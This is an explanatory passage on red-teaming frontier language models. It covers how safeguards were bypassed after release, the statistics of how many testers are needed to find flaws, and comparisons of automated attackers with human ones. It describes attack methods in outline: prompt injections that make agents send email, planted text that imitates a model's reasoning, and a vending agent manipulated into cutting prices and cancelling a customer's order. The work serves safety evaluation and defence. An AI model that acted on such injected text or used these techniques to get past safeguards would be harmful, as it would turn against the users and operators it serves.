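The most prominent discovery after a model's release involved Fable 5, which Anthropic launched on 9 June 2026. In the month before the launch, the company had doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on its cyber safeguards. Within three days of the launch, the US government had learned of a report in which Amazon researchers got past those safeguards. On 12 June the government imposed export controls, and Anthropic suspended the model for all users because it could not verify their nationality. The government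 lifted the controls on 30 June.

The tests may not have missed anything dangerous. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the Amazon researchers got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. Anthropic found that less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that all eight models it tried could produce the demonstration. Anthropic calls the task routine defensive work that its classifiers blocked only as a precaution.

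Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the flaw, but it had some outside support from Katie Moussouris, chief executive of the security company Luta Security, who read the Amazon report at Anthropic's request. She told Axios (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026) that the researchers had asked the kind of questions defenders normally ask, and that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report's contents. The safeguards failed to block something Anthropic had meant them to block, but the Amazon report is poor evidence that outsiders could unlock the model's most dangerous abilities.

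Other claims about Fable 5 are also hard to classify as problems that testing caught or missed. A hacker announced a jailbreak shortly after the launch, but Anthropic denied that it was real, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) describes automated attacks on Fable 5 and another Anthropic model, Opus 4.8, using 7,826 harmful requests. Both models resisted most attacks, but the paper concludes that the overall figures understated the remaining weakness.

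The disagreement is partly about what counts as a serious jailbreak. Anthropic has proposed a five-level scale based on four questions: how much the attacker gains beyond existing tools, how many tasks the technique works on, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easily an attacker could learn it. If the attacker gains nothing, the finding gets the lowest rating regardless of the other answers. The code demonstration in the Amazon report would presumably rate very low, because many other models could produce it.

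The scale also gives lower scores to attacks that only top attackers are likely to find. A technique that takes months of specialist work, or that a trusted finder keeps secret, scores zero for how easily an attacker could learn it. This is sensible for deciding what to repair first, but the score would jump if the finder published the method, because copying an attack may not require the rare skill needed to discover it.

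We cannot work out from public cases what share of serious flaws the tests catch. Outsiders often publicise flaws they find after a release, but the public learns about flaws found before release only if the developer or tester discloses them. Flaws that a criminal finds and keeps secret would not appear in either group.

### Can other safeguards make up for a miss?

Developers reply that one missed jailbreak need not lead to serious harm, because an attacker would still face other obstacles. In its May 2025 safeguards report, Anthropic expects someone building a weapon to need dozens of answers over weeks or months. During that time, the company could notice the activity, close the account or fix the flaw.

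Real attackers would also lack some of the advantages participants had in the public challenge. Participants learned from an automated grader whether an answer was detailed enough, while a real attacker might have to test it in a laboratory. Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged all week and did not act against people who kept triggering them. The 339 counted participants averaged almost 900 chats each. That many would be conspicuous on an ordinary account, although an attacker could spread them over several accounts.

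Sharma and colleagues illustrate the benefit with a process of many steps, in which an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each one. If the steps are independent, the chance of getting detailed answers to all ten steps of a ten-step process would be 0.6^10, or about 0.6%. That argument works well for narrow jailbreaks but fails for a universal one, because an attack that works on one step will probably work on the others too.

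Layers of defence have the same problem, so an extra layer helps most when it detects attacks in a different way from the others. Two filters that each miss 10% of attacks will together miss 1% if their mistakes are independent, but still 10% if they miss the same attacks. Cunningham and colleagues tested external classifiers and a probe, which is a simple detector that uses the main model's internal activity. They found that two classifiers made more similar mistakes than a classifier and a probe, and that combining the classifier with the probe worked best.

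Adding layers of defense made prompts from the invited bounty much less likely to succeed. When Sharma and colleagues replayed a sample of them, 14% succeeded against a model with only its usual safety training. Adding an input classifier reduced this to 2%, and adding an output classifier as well reduced it to 0.5%.

Rapid repair is useful once a developer knows about a flaw. By 30 June, Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in the Amazon report in over 99% of cases. The company also opened a HackerOne program for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 and set up a team to monitor reports around the clock. But the classifier blocked more harmless coding requests than before, and because it targeted one technique, it offers no assurance against an attack that a criminal has found and not reported.

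Developers can also weaken protection after a test when they try to reduce false alarms. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Anthropic cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false positives, while still barring work in areas such as virology and toxicology. The change may have removed only needless refusals, but Anthropic would need strong attackers to test the new settings to confirm that, since earlier results apply only to the stricter ones.

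## How many attackers a test needs

The number of attackers a test needs depends mostly on what share of the available people could find the flaw that matters. If one in five could, 14 testers will usually be enough. If one in a hundred could, the test needs about 300. If nobody in the pool could, adding more testers from it won't help.

### The chance that everyone misses a flaw

Suppose that a share q of a large pool of people could find a particular flaw in the time a test allows. A tester picked at random from the pool misses it with probability 1 − q. If n testers work independently, the chance that all of them miss it is

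(1 − q)^n

With q at 1%, a group of 50 testers misses the flaw 61% of the time. A 95% chance of detection means a miss rate of 5%, which takes n = ln 0.05 / ln 0.99, or 299 testers after rounding up. Since ln 0.05 is about −3, the number of testers needed is about 3/q when q is small.

| Share of the pool that could find the flaw | Chance that 50 testers all miss it | Testers needed for 95% detection |
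|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.001% | 14 |
| 5% | 8% | 59 |
| 1% | 61% | 299 |
| 0.2% | 90% | 1,497 |

Screening can sharply reduce the number of testers needed. If an entry test raises q from 1% to 20%, 14 testers are about as likely to find the flaw as 299 unscreened ones. This saves money and reviewers' time, and fewer people need access to sensitive systems. But the organiser still needs many applicants. A screen that raises q from 1% to 20% and keeps everyone who could find the flaw must let through 5% of applicants, so 14 testers require about 280 applicants. If the screen still raises q to 20% but rejects half of the people who could have found the flaw, it lets through only 2.5%, and the organiser needs about 560.

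Anthropic's public challenge of February 2025 gives a real case. HackerOne's *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* counts the winners as four teams among 339 participants. If each team counts as one participant, the chance that a random 50 of the 339 would have included none of the four is

(289 × 288 × 287 × 286) / (339 × 338 × 337 × 336) ≈ 53%

A random group drawn from the 339 participants would have needed 178 people for a 95% chance of including at least one winner. Only one team had a clearly universal jailbreak, and a random group of 50 would have missed that team 85% of the time. A 95% chance of including it would have required 323 people.

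These results are based on the assumption that the winners would have succeeded in any group, which may be too generous, since all four finished in the last two days. The pool of 339 is also favourable, because Anthropic counted only people who had passed at least one question. A random group of 50 from all 13,960 users would have included no winner 98.6% of the time. Real organisers don't pick at random, and 50 people with strong records might well have included a winner. However, it is unclear from the published results whether past records would have identified any of the four.

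### Why averages mislead

A model has many flaws, some much harder to find than others, so using the average q in the formula can make a test look far better than it is.

Suppose a model has two flaws. A fifth of the pool could find one of them, and only one person in 500 could find the other. Fifty testers would almost never miss the easy flaw but would miss the hard one 90% of the time, so the average miss rate is about 45%. Using the average q of 10.1% in the formula instead gives a miss rate of 0.899^50, or 0.5%. Even 45% understates the safety risk, because there is a 90% chance that the testers leave at least one flaw for an attacker to use.

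The error always goes in this direction. Plotted against q, the curve (1 − q)^n bends upwards, so the average of its values is at least as high as its value at the average. (Mathematicians call this Jensen's inequality.)

*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) models repeated attacks by assuming that each harmful request has its own chance of success per attempt. It assumes these chances follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. The share of requests that have not succeeded after N attempts then falls roughly as N^(−α). A small α means that many requests have a very low chance of success per attempt.

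The same algebra applies to testers and flaws. With α = 0.5 and β = 4.5, the average q is 10%. If every flaw had a q of exactly 10%, 50 testers would miss 0.5% of them. Under the Beta distribution, they would miss 28%, and 500 testers would still miss 9%. Using ten times as many testers only cuts the misses to about a third, because nearly all the flaws that the first 50 miss are hard to find.

If an organiser picks testers at random, the chance of missing a given flaw depends only on the share of the pool that could find it, however much the testers differ. Those differences matter when the organiser can tell testers apart and choose them deliberately.

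### Blind spots that a whole pool shares

If nobody in a pool could find a flaw, q is zero, and the chance that all n attackers miss it, (1 − q)^n, is 1 for every n. For instance, a developer that recruits only English speakers won't learn about a weakness that appears only in Swahili, whether it hires 50 or 5,000.

The organiser usually doesn't know whether such a blind spot exists. If there is a 30% chance that nobody in a pool could find some flaw, and otherwise 10% of its members could, the chance that n testers all miss it is 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.9^n. This is 30.4% with 50 testers and 30.0% with 500, so the extra 450 people reduce the chance of missing the flaw by only about 0.4 percentage points.

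If the organiser instead takes 25 people from each of two such pools, and the pools' blind spots are independent, the miss rate is (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.9^25)², or about 12%. This is much lower than with 50 people from one pool, because two pools are less likely to share a blind spot than one pool is to have it. The advantage would shrink if both pools had learned from the same examples or came from the same online community.

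Screening can also create a blind spot, because an entry test usually consists of known attacks and so selects people who are good at those. It may raise q from 1% to 20% for a flaw that resembles the ones in the test, and lower it to zero for a flaw that needs a different background to find. A sensible organiser would keep some places for people with unusual expertise, even if they score badly on the test.

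### Estimating what nobody found

The calculations so far assume a value for q, which an organiser rarely knows. After a test, the organiser can instead count how many people found each type of attack. If several people found every type, the testers have probably found most of what this pool could find, but if only one person found each type, there are probably more that nobody found.

Ecologists use the same reasoning to estimate how many species they have missed, and linguists have applied it to words. *The Statistical Compass* (2026) describes how the statisticians Efron and Thisted treated Shakespeare's known writings as a sample of his vocabulary. Their models were consistent with his knowing at least 35,000 words beyond those he used.

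The simplest estimate of how many new types of attack the next attacker will find is Q₁/n, where n is the number of attackers so far and Q₁ is the number of types that exactly one of them found. It comes from I. J. Good, who credited it to Alan Turing. To derive it, suppose a random attacker finds a given type with probability p. The chance that n attackers miss it and the next one finds it is p(1 − p)^n. The chance that exactly one of the n finds it is n·p(1 − p)^(n−1), and dividing this by n gives almost the same expression. When each observation can belong to only one type, Q₁/n also estimates the missing mass, the probability that the next observation is of a type nobody has seen.

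*An Upper Bound on the Probability* (Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas, 2026) proposes this estimate for deciding when to release software and describes it as a conservative upper bound on the chance that a user meets an unseen defect. The estimate is conservative only on average. In the paper's simulation with 20 equally common bugs and 50 reports, it averaged 8.1% and the true probability averaged 7.7%, but it was below the true probability in 43% of the samples.

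#### A lower bound on the total

Estimating how many types exist is harder, because the missing mass could be one type with a 1% chance of turning up or a thousand types with a 0.001% chance each. For this reason the statistician Anne Chao proposed estimating only a minimum, as Liyanage, Böhme and colleagues (2023) explain in *Reachable Coverage*. Her Chao2 estimate uses Q₁ and also Q₂, the number of types that exactly two attackers found. One way to derive it is as follows:

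1. Add up over all types the chance that nobody finds each one. The expected number of unseen types is Q₀ = Σ(1 − p)^n.
2. In the same way, the expected value of Q₁ is n·Σp(1 − p)^(n−1), and that of Q₂ is ½n(n − 1)·Σp²(1 − p)^(n−2).
3. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the square of the sum in Q₁ is at most the sum in Q₀ multiplied by the sum in Q₂.
4. Rearranging this gives a minimum for the expected number of unseen types:

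Q₀ ≥ ((n − 1)/n) × Q₁² / (2Q₂)

The Chao2 estimate is the number of types already found plus the estimated number not yet found. It equals the true total only if every type is equally easy to find, so the true total is higher when some types are harder to find than others.

Suppose 60 attackers find 18 types of attack in a test. Nine types have only one finder each, four have two, and the other five have three or more. The estimated minimum number of unseen types is (59/60) × 81/8, or about 10, so the estimated total is at least 28. The test's coverage is at most about 18/28, or 64%.

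Adding another attacker from the same pool should reveal about 9/60 = 0.15 new types, or one for every six or seven people. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) gives a formula for larger additions that accounts for new types appearing less often as the test continues. Here, it predicts that 60 more attackers would find about six more types, and that reaching 95% of the estimated total would take about 131 more attackers. The second prediction is less reliable, because *Rarity of Singletons Matters & Supplementary Materials* (2026) notes that a related method, the Good–Toulmin estimate, performs well until the sample has doubled but can become unstable beyond that.

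All these estimates depend on how the organiser defines a type. If two attacks that differ by one word count as different types, nearly every type will have only one finder and the estimated total will be enormous. If all attacks that use a fictional setting count as one type, a new and dangerous version will look like a repeat. The test also looks more complete than it is when attackers share tricks, because fewer types then have a single finder.

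### Recounting without the top attackers

The organiser can use the same record to see how much a test depended on particular people, by removing the top attackers, counting the types again and repeating the estimate.

Suppose that three people in the invented test were the sole finders of six of the nine single-finder types. Two of the three were also the only finders of one of the two-person types. Without them, those seven types disappear. Two other two-person types are left with one finder, and one three-person type is left with two. The recount looks like this:

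| | All 60 attackers | Without the top three |
|---|---|---|
| Types found | 18 | 11 |
| Types with one finder | 9 | 5 |
| Types with two finders | 4 | 2 |
| Estimated minimum total | 28 | 17 |
| Estimated coverage | 64% | 64% |

Removing the top three attackers, 5% of the total, loses 39% of the types. Removing three attackers at random would lose only about half a type on average, so this test depended heavily on its top three.

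An organiser could not detect this loss from the estimates. With only the other 57 people, the estimated minimum would have been 17 types, fewer than the 18 that the full group actually found. The estimated coverage would still have been 64%, although the 57 had found only 39% of the 28 types estimated from the full record. Chao2 estimates the number of unseen types from the rare finds, so it cannot account for types that only the missing people could find.

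A recount can also exaggerate dependence. Someone may rank among the top three partly by luck, and if people are chosen because they found rare types, removing them will always lose some of those types. To reduce this problem, an organiser can pick the top attackers by their results on half of the tasks and do the recount on the other half. Some of the remaining attackers might also have found the lost types with more time.

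### How well the estimates work in software testing

Most evidence about these methods comes from fuzzers, programs that feed software huge numbers of random or slightly altered inputs and record which ones crash it. Böhme treats each input as an animal that an ecologist has caught, and each program behaviour, such as a path through the code or a type of crash, as a species. He ran AFL, a popular fuzzer, on six open-source programs for a total of 8.2 months. The estimates had fairly low bias and improved as the number of inputs grew.

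Liyanage and colleagues later found more serious problems. They tested seven estimators, including Chao2, on how many blocks of code a fuzzer could eventually reach. On five small programs where they knew the answer, most of the estimators ended up within 15% of it. On larger programs, the fuzzer often went on to pass the supposed maximum:

| Program | Reached after one day | Chao2 estimate at that point | Reached after one week |
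|---|---|---|---|
| gif2png | 486 | 486 | 506 |
| jsoncpp | 1,113 | 1,113 | 1,124 |
| freetype2 | 6,294 | 6,836 | 7,204 |
| ffmpeg | 15,296 | 17,237 | 22,555 |

For gif2png, all seven estimators gave 486 blocks after the first day, implying that none remained to be found, but the fuzzer then found 20 more. The ffmpeg estimate was nearly a quarter below what the fuzzer reached within a week. Chao2 is meant as a minimum, so exceeding it does not contradict the theory, but an organiser who used it to decide when to stop would have stopped too early.

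One possible reason is that modern fuzzers adapt. When an input reaches new code, the fuzzer makes more inputs like it, so the chance of finding each behaviour changes during the test, but the estimates assume it stays roughly constant. *Evaluating Impact of Coverage Feedback on Estimators for Maximum Reachability in Fuzzing* (Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues, 2026) sets out a plan to check this by comparing ordinary fuzzers with ones that ignore feedback. The study will also test a proposed rule that the estimates become reliable once as many behaviours have been found twice as have been found once. The invented red-teaming test, with nine types found once and four found twice, would not meet that rule.

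Human attackers adapt much more than fuzzers do. They study what nearly worked, read about other people's tricks and give up on targets that look hopeless. Counting attackers instead of attempts, as in the invented case, avoids some of this problem because it doesn't require one person's attempts to be independent of each other. It does not help if attackers copy each other or if later recruits are better than earlier ones.

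Language models also break one of Böhme's technical requirements, that the same input always produce the same behaviour. He suggests treating random choices as part of the input. In red-teaming, an attack type with a low success rate would then count as harder to find, which is reasonable.

#### The cost of each extra find

Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, used more than four years of processor time on almost 300 programs to study how the number of bugs found grows with computing power. With twice as many machines, a fuzzer finds the same bugs in half the time. But finding new bugs at a steady rate requires exponentially more machines. In one example, a company that has stopped finding bugs with 25,000 machines moves to 2.5 million and finds five more. Once the company has fixed those, an attacker using the same fuzzer would need 250 million machines to find up to five others.

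This fits Brady and colleagues' theory, in which each doubling of the number of tests finds the same number of bugs. The formula for missed flaws gives a similar pattern. If a system has one flaw with a q of 10%, one with 1%, one with 0.1% and so on, about 30 testers will usually find the first, 300 the second and 3,000 the third.

Böhme and Falk estimated the results for these larger fleets without running them. They took long runs and divided the times, assuming that twice as many machines produce twice as many inputs per minute. Their result therefore applies to adding more of the same tester, not to adding a new person with different habits.

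The rate of discovery also falls faster for simple fuzzers than for people. According to *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields* (2022), the fuzzers' rate falls as t^(−α), where t is time and α is between 2 and 4, so the rate in week ten is at most 1% of the rate in week one. In the bounty programs that Maillart and colleagues studied, the week-ten rate was still about 40% of the week-one rate. A varied crowd's rate therefore probably falls more slowly than that of Böhme and Falk's machines, although bounty programs also gain new participants and new code, which slows the decline.

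### Forecasting failures from a small sample

Counting types works only after a test has had some successes. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, developed a method for tests that have had none. It relies on the fact that a query which seems to fail may still have a small chance of producing a harmful answer. The method works in four steps:

1. For each test query, measure p, the probability that the model responds with the unwanted behaviour.
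2. Convert p to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which is higher for riskier queries.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line between each score and the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high.
4. Extend the line to a share of 1/n, which gives a forecast for the riskiest of n queries.

Suppose the riskiest query in 100 has a p of 10⁻⁶ and the riskiest in 1,000 has a p of 10⁻⁴. Ten times as many queries shrinks the exponent by a third, from −6 to −4. If this trend continues, the riskiest query in 10,000 will have a p of 10^−2.67, or about 0.2%, and the riskiest in 100,000 will have a p of 10^−1.78, or about 1.7%. A developer could therefore expect trouble at that scale even if every test query had failed.

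Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous substances, using 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the probability for the riskiest query among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time, rising to 86% when they used 900 queries to forecast for 90,000. The average error over all settings was equivalent to a factor of about 50, so some misses were very large. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores.

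They also used the forecasts to choose between many cheap attacks from one language model and fewer expensive ones from a more capable model, much as an organiser might choose between a crowd and a few experts. The forecasts identified the better option 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always making the more common choice. When the true difference was more than a hundredfold, the forecasts were right 79% of the time. They are useful when the difference is large, but offer only a modest improvement when the decision is close.

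The main limitation is that the test queries and the later ones came from the same source. Jones and colleagues did not study attackers who change their queries in response to the model, or any other difference between test and deployment. The method can forecast what another 90,000 queries of the same kind would achieve, but not what a kind of attack missing from the test set would achieve.

*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) fine-tunes AI agents so that small tests predict their worst failures more accurately, with little or no loss of safety or performance. According to the paper, forecasts may still be wrong if deployment includes a rare kind of input that was missing from the test.

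*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports reliable forecasts for unseen queries, but the forecasting task was fairly easy. The paper used 25 paraphrases of each of 309 harmful requests and randomly assigned 30% of the 7,725 queries to the test set and the rest to the deployment set. If the split ignored which request each paraphrase came from, nearly every request in the deployment set also had a paraphrase in the test set.

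Other researchers have made p easier to measure. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) estimates the probability of individual rare events, which could be used in Jones and colleagues' forecasts. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, repeatedly shift their sampling budget towards partly written answers that seem more likely to end in the rare behaviour. Both methods could reduce the computation needed to detect that an apparently failed attack nearly worked, but neither generates ideas for new attacks.

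### Why weak attackers' failures set no limit on strong ones

Suppose a developer thinks there is a 50% chance that a model has a certain serious flaw, and a test then finds nothing. Bayes' rule gives the probability that the flaw exists anyway:

(1 − q)^n / (1 + (1 − q)^n)

If a flaw has a 50% chance of existing before a test, how far a test that finds nothing lowers that probability depends on the testers' skill as well as their number. If 14 screened testers each had a 20% chance of finding the flaw if it existed, the probability falls to about 4%. If 50 testers each had a 1% chance, it falls only to 38%. If 5,000 testers had no chance, it stays at 50%, because they would have found nothing whether or not the flaw existed.

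If none of n testers breaks the system, the share of similar people who could, q, is unlikely to be above about 3/n at the usual 95% level. None of the 183 active participants in Anthropic's invited bounty found a universal jailbreak, so probably no more than 1.6% of similar people could have found one under the same conditions. In the public challenge, one team among 339 participants found one, a rate of 0.3%, which is well below that limit.

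A limit of this kind does not carry over to different people. Böhme points out that every estimate applies only to the region the tester can search, just as a net cannot catch insects smaller than its mesh. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas similarly distinguish fuzzers from users, because a bug that a fuzzer rarely triggers may be one users meet every day. A criminal with rare expertise is also not a random draw from a group of contest participants. So when outside experts broke Anthropic's two-stage classifier system, their success did not contradict any estimate someone could have made from the bounty queries.

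A developer can get some evidence of its testers' strength by testing them on a flaw it already knows about, such as a serious, unpublished flaw in an older system. If 10 of 50 testers find it, q is about 20% for flaws of that difficulty, and a clean result on the new system is some evidence that it has no flaws that are equally easy to find. If none of them finds it, the developer learns that the group is too weak, or the time too short, before relying on the group's results. Even a group that passes may be unable to find a harder flaw, so the developer should use the hardest flaw it knows of.

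## How automated attackers compare with the best people

In an experiment from October 2025, a large group of people broke more AI systems than an automated attacker, which did about as well as a strong individual. By July 2026, OpenAI had trained an automated attacker that scored far higher than OpenAI's figure for human attackers. Neither experiment compared a program with the very best people on equal terms, so it is still unclear whether software can replace them.

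### One search against hundreds of people

Nasr and colleagues ran a competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes, and compared the results with those of an automated search on 29 shared scenarios. Each scenario required a prompt injection, such as text that made a model send an email when the user had only asked about a calendar event. The scenarios combined several models with several defences.

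| Attacker | Scenarios broken |
|---|---|
| All participants together | 100% |
| Best person who tried all 29 | 75% |
| Automated search, up to 800 queries per scenario | 69% |
| The other two people who tried all 29 | Below 69% |

The search broke 20 of the 29 scenarios and the best person broke about 22, so the difference between them was small. The search repeated four steps:

1. **Propose.** A language model wrote new attacks after reading a selection of earlier attempts and their results.
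2. **Score.** The program tried each attack on the target. A second model commented on the response and graded it from 1 to 10.
3. **Select.** The program kept the best attempts of various lengths and kinds, so that one promising trick did not crowd out the others.
4. **Update.** It stored the new results and drew another selection for the next round.

The grades matter because most attempts fail. A failed attack that gets the target to draft the attacker's email but not send it is a better starting point than one with no effect. If attempts were graded only as pass or fail, the search would be close to random guessing. Human attackers follow roughly the same four steps but score attempts by their own judgement.

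The group's 100% and the search's 69% are not a fair comparison, as Nasr and colleagues acknowledge. A scenario counted as broken if any participant broke it, and up to about 500 people tried each one, while the search had a single run. If 300 people each have a 2% chance of breaking a scenario, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.98^300, or 99.8%, even though each person is far weaker than a program that succeeds 69% of the time. The group also needed fewer queries than the search, but its speed on each scenario was that of its quickest member.

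The search would probably have broken more scenarios with more runs, because its results varied a lot between runs. If each run had an independent 69% chance on every scenario, three runs would break 97% of them. The real gain would be smaller, because some scenarios were harder than others. In a larger set of tests, the search succeeded 99% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro with one defence and 47% of the time against GPT-5 Mini with the same defence. The search usually stopped improving after 100 to 200 queries, so spending further queries on a new run would probably work better than continuing.

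The comparison with individuals is fairer, but only three of the 500 people tried all 29 scenarios, and a stronger attacker than any of them may have skipped a few. People also put more effort into some scenarios than others, while the program had the same budget for each.

### Why the group beat its best member

The best person who tried all 29 scenarios missed about seven that other participants broke. An organiser who had hired only that person would have overlooked about a quarter of the known weaknesses. This supports using several attackers, although three or four might have been enough to break all 29 scenarios.

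Incentives may explain some of those misses. A successful attack earned 5,000 points minus the number of tokens submitted, and the shortest successful attack on each challenge won $200. So participants had reason to keep shortening attacks that already worked instead of trying the scenarios they had not broken. In Gray Swan's 2025 challenge, which rewarded people for the number of combinations they broke, five people tied at what was probably the maximum. The best individuals may need less help from a crowd when the rules reward covering everything.

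Adding the search to the best person could also have closed much of the gap. If their misses were independent, together they would have missed about 8% of the scenarios (0.25 × 0.31), or roughly two. If the search failed on every scenario the person missed, they would still have missed seven.

The 29 scenarios also overlapped. The organisers generally tested each defence on one pair of tasks (the user's and the attacker's) with several models, so one good idea could break a number of scenarios. Nasr and colleagues noticed no completely new strategy among the search's attacks. The experiment therefore shows that a program can apply known kinds of attack about as well as a strong person, but it is weak evidence about whether a program can invent new ones.

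### Do stronger attackers choose automation?

People can also write programs to help them attack, and those who do so succeed more often. In *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*, Mulla, Dawson and colleagues (2025) studied 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users of Crucible, a website where people attack language models in 30 challenges, many of which involve getting a chatbot to reveal a secret. When users used automation on a challenge, they solved it 69.5% of the time, compared with 47.6% when they worked only by hand.

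Automation was rare, at 5.2%. The paper calls this a share of users, but it matches the share of cases (347 of about 6,630).

The people who automated did not simply choose easier challenges. Based on the paper's manual success rate for each challenge, manual users would have had an estimated success rate of about 48% on the mix of challenges the automators chose, almost the same as manual users' actual rate.

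Persistence is a more likely explanation for the gap in success. Automated sessions averaged 472.5 attempts, while manual ones averaged 8.0. About 2% of all attempts on Crucible succeeded. At that rate, eight independent attempts would include at least one success 15% of the time, and 472 would almost always include one. Real attempts are not independent, and people who used automation still failed in 30% of cases, but the difference in volume is large enough to explain the whole gap.

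The way Mulla and colleagues identified automation adds to this problem. They first labelled sessions with more than 1,000 requests as automated and those with ten or fewer as manual, so someone who tried twice and gave up counted as a manual failure. They then used a trained classifier and language models to judge less obvious cases.

Stronger users probably chose automation more often, since writing an attack program takes some technical skill, although Crucible made it easier by supplying sample code. The study did not control for skill. A better test would compare the same person's results with and without automation on challenges of similar difficulty.

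Manual work was often faster when it succeeded. The median time to a solution was 1.5 minutes by hand and 11.6 minutes with automation. (These medians imply a ratio of nearly eight, but the paper reports 5.2.) But people rarely write a program for a puzzle they can solve in two minutes, so the automated cases include more of the slow puzzles. In one example, a person needed 12 attempts to extract a secret by presenting the request as a game. In another, a program tried 614 variations of a database query before one succeeded, and a person would probably have given up long before then.

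### Attackers trained for the job

Nasr and colleagues compared people with a search that used an ordinary language model, but developers have since trained models specifically to attack. In December 2025, OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* described using such an attacker on the company's web browser. According to Damianakis and Psounis, Google rewards the automated attacker it uses on Gemini 4 for finding new ways to manipulate the model instead of new wordings. They also quote Anthropic's warning, in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, that testing only against fixed sets of known attacks can create "a false sense of security".

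In July 2026, OpenAI announced GPT-Red, an automated attacker that it uses only internally. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues trained it by self-play (*GPT-Red*, 2026). GPT-Red earned a reward when its attack succeeded, and the defending models earned one for resisting the attack and finishing the user's task. As the defenders improved, old attacks stopped working and GPT-Red had to find new ones. The training used about as much computing power as the same stage of training for OpenAI's recent main models.

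OpenAI tested GPT-Red against GPT-5.1 in a copy of Gray Swan's indirect prompt injection competition, using scenarios that were not part of GPT-Red's training. According to OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-Red* (2026), GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for humans.

Wallace and colleagues describe their 13% as an average attack success rate, and an average over people or attempts can be far below what the participants achieve as a group. If 100 people each break a different 13% of scenarios, they may together break every one. Nasr and colleagues' 100% for humans counted a success by any participant, so the two human figures are probably not comparable.

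The average also includes many weak or casual participants. GPT-Red did much better than a typical human attempt, but the person who wrote the template that worked in 21 scenarios might have come much closer to GPT-Red. Wallace and colleagues caution that people may find new scenarios or classes of attack that GPT-Red would not consider.

GPT-Red also had more experience with its target than the human participants, who did not know which model they were attacking. It had practised on OpenAI models up to GPT-5.5, and during training it often received the probabilities that the defending model assigned to each token, which outsiders normally cannot see. These advantages make the comparison less fair, but they would be useful to a developer testing its own model.

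GPT-5.5, which had no special training, did about as well as the human average when it had to write a single attack without testing it. It did much better when it could try attacks on the target and revise them, and GPT-Red did better still. In a separate test with ten data-theft tasks, the two models made similar progress on the easier tasks, but GPT-5.5 then stalled while GPT-Red continued to succeed on harder ones.

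#### Can a program invent an attack?

The best human attackers are most valuable when they find something nobody else has thought of. An early version of GPT-Red appears to have done this. It discovered that planted text could imitate a model's private reasoning, so that the model treated the attacker's conclusions as its own. OpenAI says these attacks reached a success rate above 95% on GPT-5.1. A research team independently discovered the same idea at about the same time.

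OpenAI also had GPT-Red attack an AI agent that ran a vending machine in the company's office. After practising only on a simulated version, GPT-Red got the real agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50, and cancel another customer's order.

The evidence is weaker for jailbreaks, including the universal ones that Anthropic's bounties looked for. Wallace and colleagues say GPT-Red was trained less on jailbreaks, on attacks that use images, and on attacks that take several turns. Its success with prompt injection does not show that it could replace the experts who broke Anthropic's two-stage classifier system.

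A fairer test would enter a program in a public competition under the same rules as everyone else, compare it with each of the top ten people, and record which scenarios only the program broke and which only people broke. Opportunities are frequent. Gray Swan ran five rounds of its indirect prompt injection competition between January and August 2026, according to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

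### Do more capable models make better attackers?

Automated attackers have tended to improve along with the models behind them. In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) tested more than 600 pairs of attacking and target models with four kinds of jailbreak. They first removed the attacking models' safety training so that refusals to attack would not be mistaken for a lack of skill.

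An attacker's average success rose almost in a straight line with its score on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning. Success fell sharply once the target's score exceeded the attacker's. To model this, Panfilov and colleagues converted success rates and test scores to log-odds,

logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p))

and, for each target, fitted a straight line between the log-odds of success and the capability gap, which is logit(attacker's score) − logit(target's score). On the original scale, the line becomes an S-shaped curve. Success is high when the attacker is well ahead, falls quickly in the middle and approaches zero when the attacker is far behind.

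They also used the curve to forecast how well human attackers would do, representing a person by a score of 89.8%. The gap between that person and the target is 2.17 − 0.49 = 1.68 when the target scores 62%, but 2.17 − 2.94 = −0.77 when it scores 95%. They therefore predict that people will become steadily less effective as models improve.

Attacks will probably become harder for most people, as the forecast says, and the UK AI Security Institute's experts did need more time on newer models. The forecast is less convincing for top attackers. Exam scores measure their ability only crudely, as the lawyer who led Gray Swan's original Arena illustrates. Even among models, scores in social sciences such as psychology predicted attacking success better than scores in science and mathematics. Safety training also matters independently of capability, since four early Llama models were much harder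 to break than their scores would predict.

The forecast also assumes that a person's ability stays fixed, but people can use new models to help them attack. The relevant comparison may soon be between a program working alone and a skilled person directing one.

If newer models become harder to break, fewer people will be able to find the remaining flaws. A test that relies on people will then depend more on its top attackers, unless programs improve quickly enough to take over.

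### Programs have favourite tricks too

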